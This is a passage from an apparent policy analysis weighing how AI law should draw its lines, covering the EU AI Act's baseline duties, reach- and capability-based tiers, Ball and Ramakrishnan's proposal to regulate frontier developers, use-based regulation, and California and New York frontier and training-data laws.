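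A tier based on reach also has a timing problem, which Bommasani acknowledges. A model has no users until it is on the market, so its developer cannot know during training whether the extra duties will apply. The delay matters less for duties that a provider can meet after release, such as reporting incidents and testing the finished model. A tier based on reach would therefore work better as an addition to the baseline than as a replacement for it. For the closed model in the example, the extra duties would apply automatically, whereas now the Commission can impose them only by designating the model.

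Tiers based on capability could apply before a model is released, but they depend on good tests. In 2023 Bommasani called such tests promising but immature. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if those abilities trigger regulation. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having the AI Office or an independent laboratory run the tests, at public expense for small developers.

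The open-source exemption already makes duties depend on how a model is released, but it reflects only how much information an open release makes public. A finer scale could reflect how much control the developer keeps. The provider of the closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once and monitor how they use the model, while the university cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. That is a reason to expect more monitoring from closed providers and more care before release from open ones.

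### Should the law regulate developers instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main subject of regulation. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, includes a sample law for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced, general AI. Ball wrote it before joining the White House's science office.

Some argue that a single model is a poor unit to regulate because modern AI systems combine several models with other software and developers change them constantly. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched its larger predecessor o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although it probably fell below the usual compute thresholds. Any law that requires a disclosure for each new model must define "new". The AI Act has this difficulty too, since a provider can present a new release as an update to an old model.

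Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each large developer report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Each public model would also need an up-to-date document on its intended behaviour, but the developer could decide which models to group together. This would end arguments over what counts as new. However, grouping can hide what readers need to know about training data, as it did when Google used one summary to cover whole families of differently trained models.

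Some dangers also come from how a company behaves and would not appear in a model's documentation. A developer might guard its algorithmic secrets badly, fail to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. These dangers are a convincing reason to regulate how frontier companies behave, but they have little bearing on a university with a 3-billion-parameter model.

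A company could try to avoid the spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a division would be obvious. Measuring research spending also avoids part of Bommasani's objection to using company size, because a firm with few employees can spend billions on computing.

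They are less confident about dangerous abilities spreading to models far behind the frontier. They accept that their approach might be inadequate if this happens, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. The distilled model is the kind of development they have in mind.

The larger problem is that the proposal addresses a different need from the baseline. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit it to frontier risks and accept that other rules may exist alongside it, so it is more an alternative to Article 55 than to Article 53. The photographer has the same interest in an image generator whether or not its developer spends $1 billion a year.

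The US executive branch is also actively considering self-regulation by frontier developers, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. Under the proposal, an industry organisation would set rules that legally bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Membership would again depend on being at the frontier, so developers of ordinary models would have no duties.

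### Should the law regulate only uses?

France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that the danger lies in how people use AI. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers rules for domestic applications of AI broadly feasible, but thinks traditional regulation works much less well for the development of frontier systems, partly because compliance is hard to verify. Compliance with the baseline is also hard to verify.

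Supporters also expect rules on how AI is used to leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules are lighter overall, because the rules apply to many more companies. They cite a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. Read literally, the bill might have covered a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions about AI that even specialists might struggle with.

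That last point supports the baseline. The more a law requires of the recruitment firm, the more the firm needs to know about the model, and a law that regulated only uses would leave the firm to negotiate for that information. Defenders of such a law could answer that the firm can choose a supplier with good documentation. This works if several suitable suppliers compete on openness, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies that sell mainly to businesses do disclose more. It works less well for a firm that uses the model through another company's product.

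A law that regulated only uses would not help the photographer, because she objects to the copying of her pictures during training, which happens before anyone uses the model. Copyright law would still apply, but she would find it harder to learn whom to sue.

### How do American states draw the line?

American states have separated safety from data transparency more sharply than the EU has. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, counts three states with laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's baseline threshold, but requires a published safety framework only if the developer has annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss combining model and company thresholds in this way. New York's law likewise applies only to frontier developers.

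These laws would impose no duties for any of the four models in the example. Training even the closed model took less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold. The two states, like the EU, therefore have no safety minimum for ordinary models.

The EU requires more of frontier model providers, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. The Commission can judge whether they have done so. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* objects that American law, by contrast, does not require a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI.

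California takes a much broader approach to training data. Its AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, regardless of compute or revenue. Shen and colleagues list what the summary must cover, including the sources and their purposes, the number of data points, personal information, copyrighted material, synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. It does not have to list scraped domains, so a photographer could learn less about web scraping from it than from a properly completed EU form.

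California's AB 2013 shows that a legislature can require basic data disclosure without deciding which models are large or general enough to be covered. The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works or performs. The start-up that adapted an existing model using 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP would probably have to publish a data summary if it offered the result to the public in California, but the Commission's guidelines would not require one in the EU.
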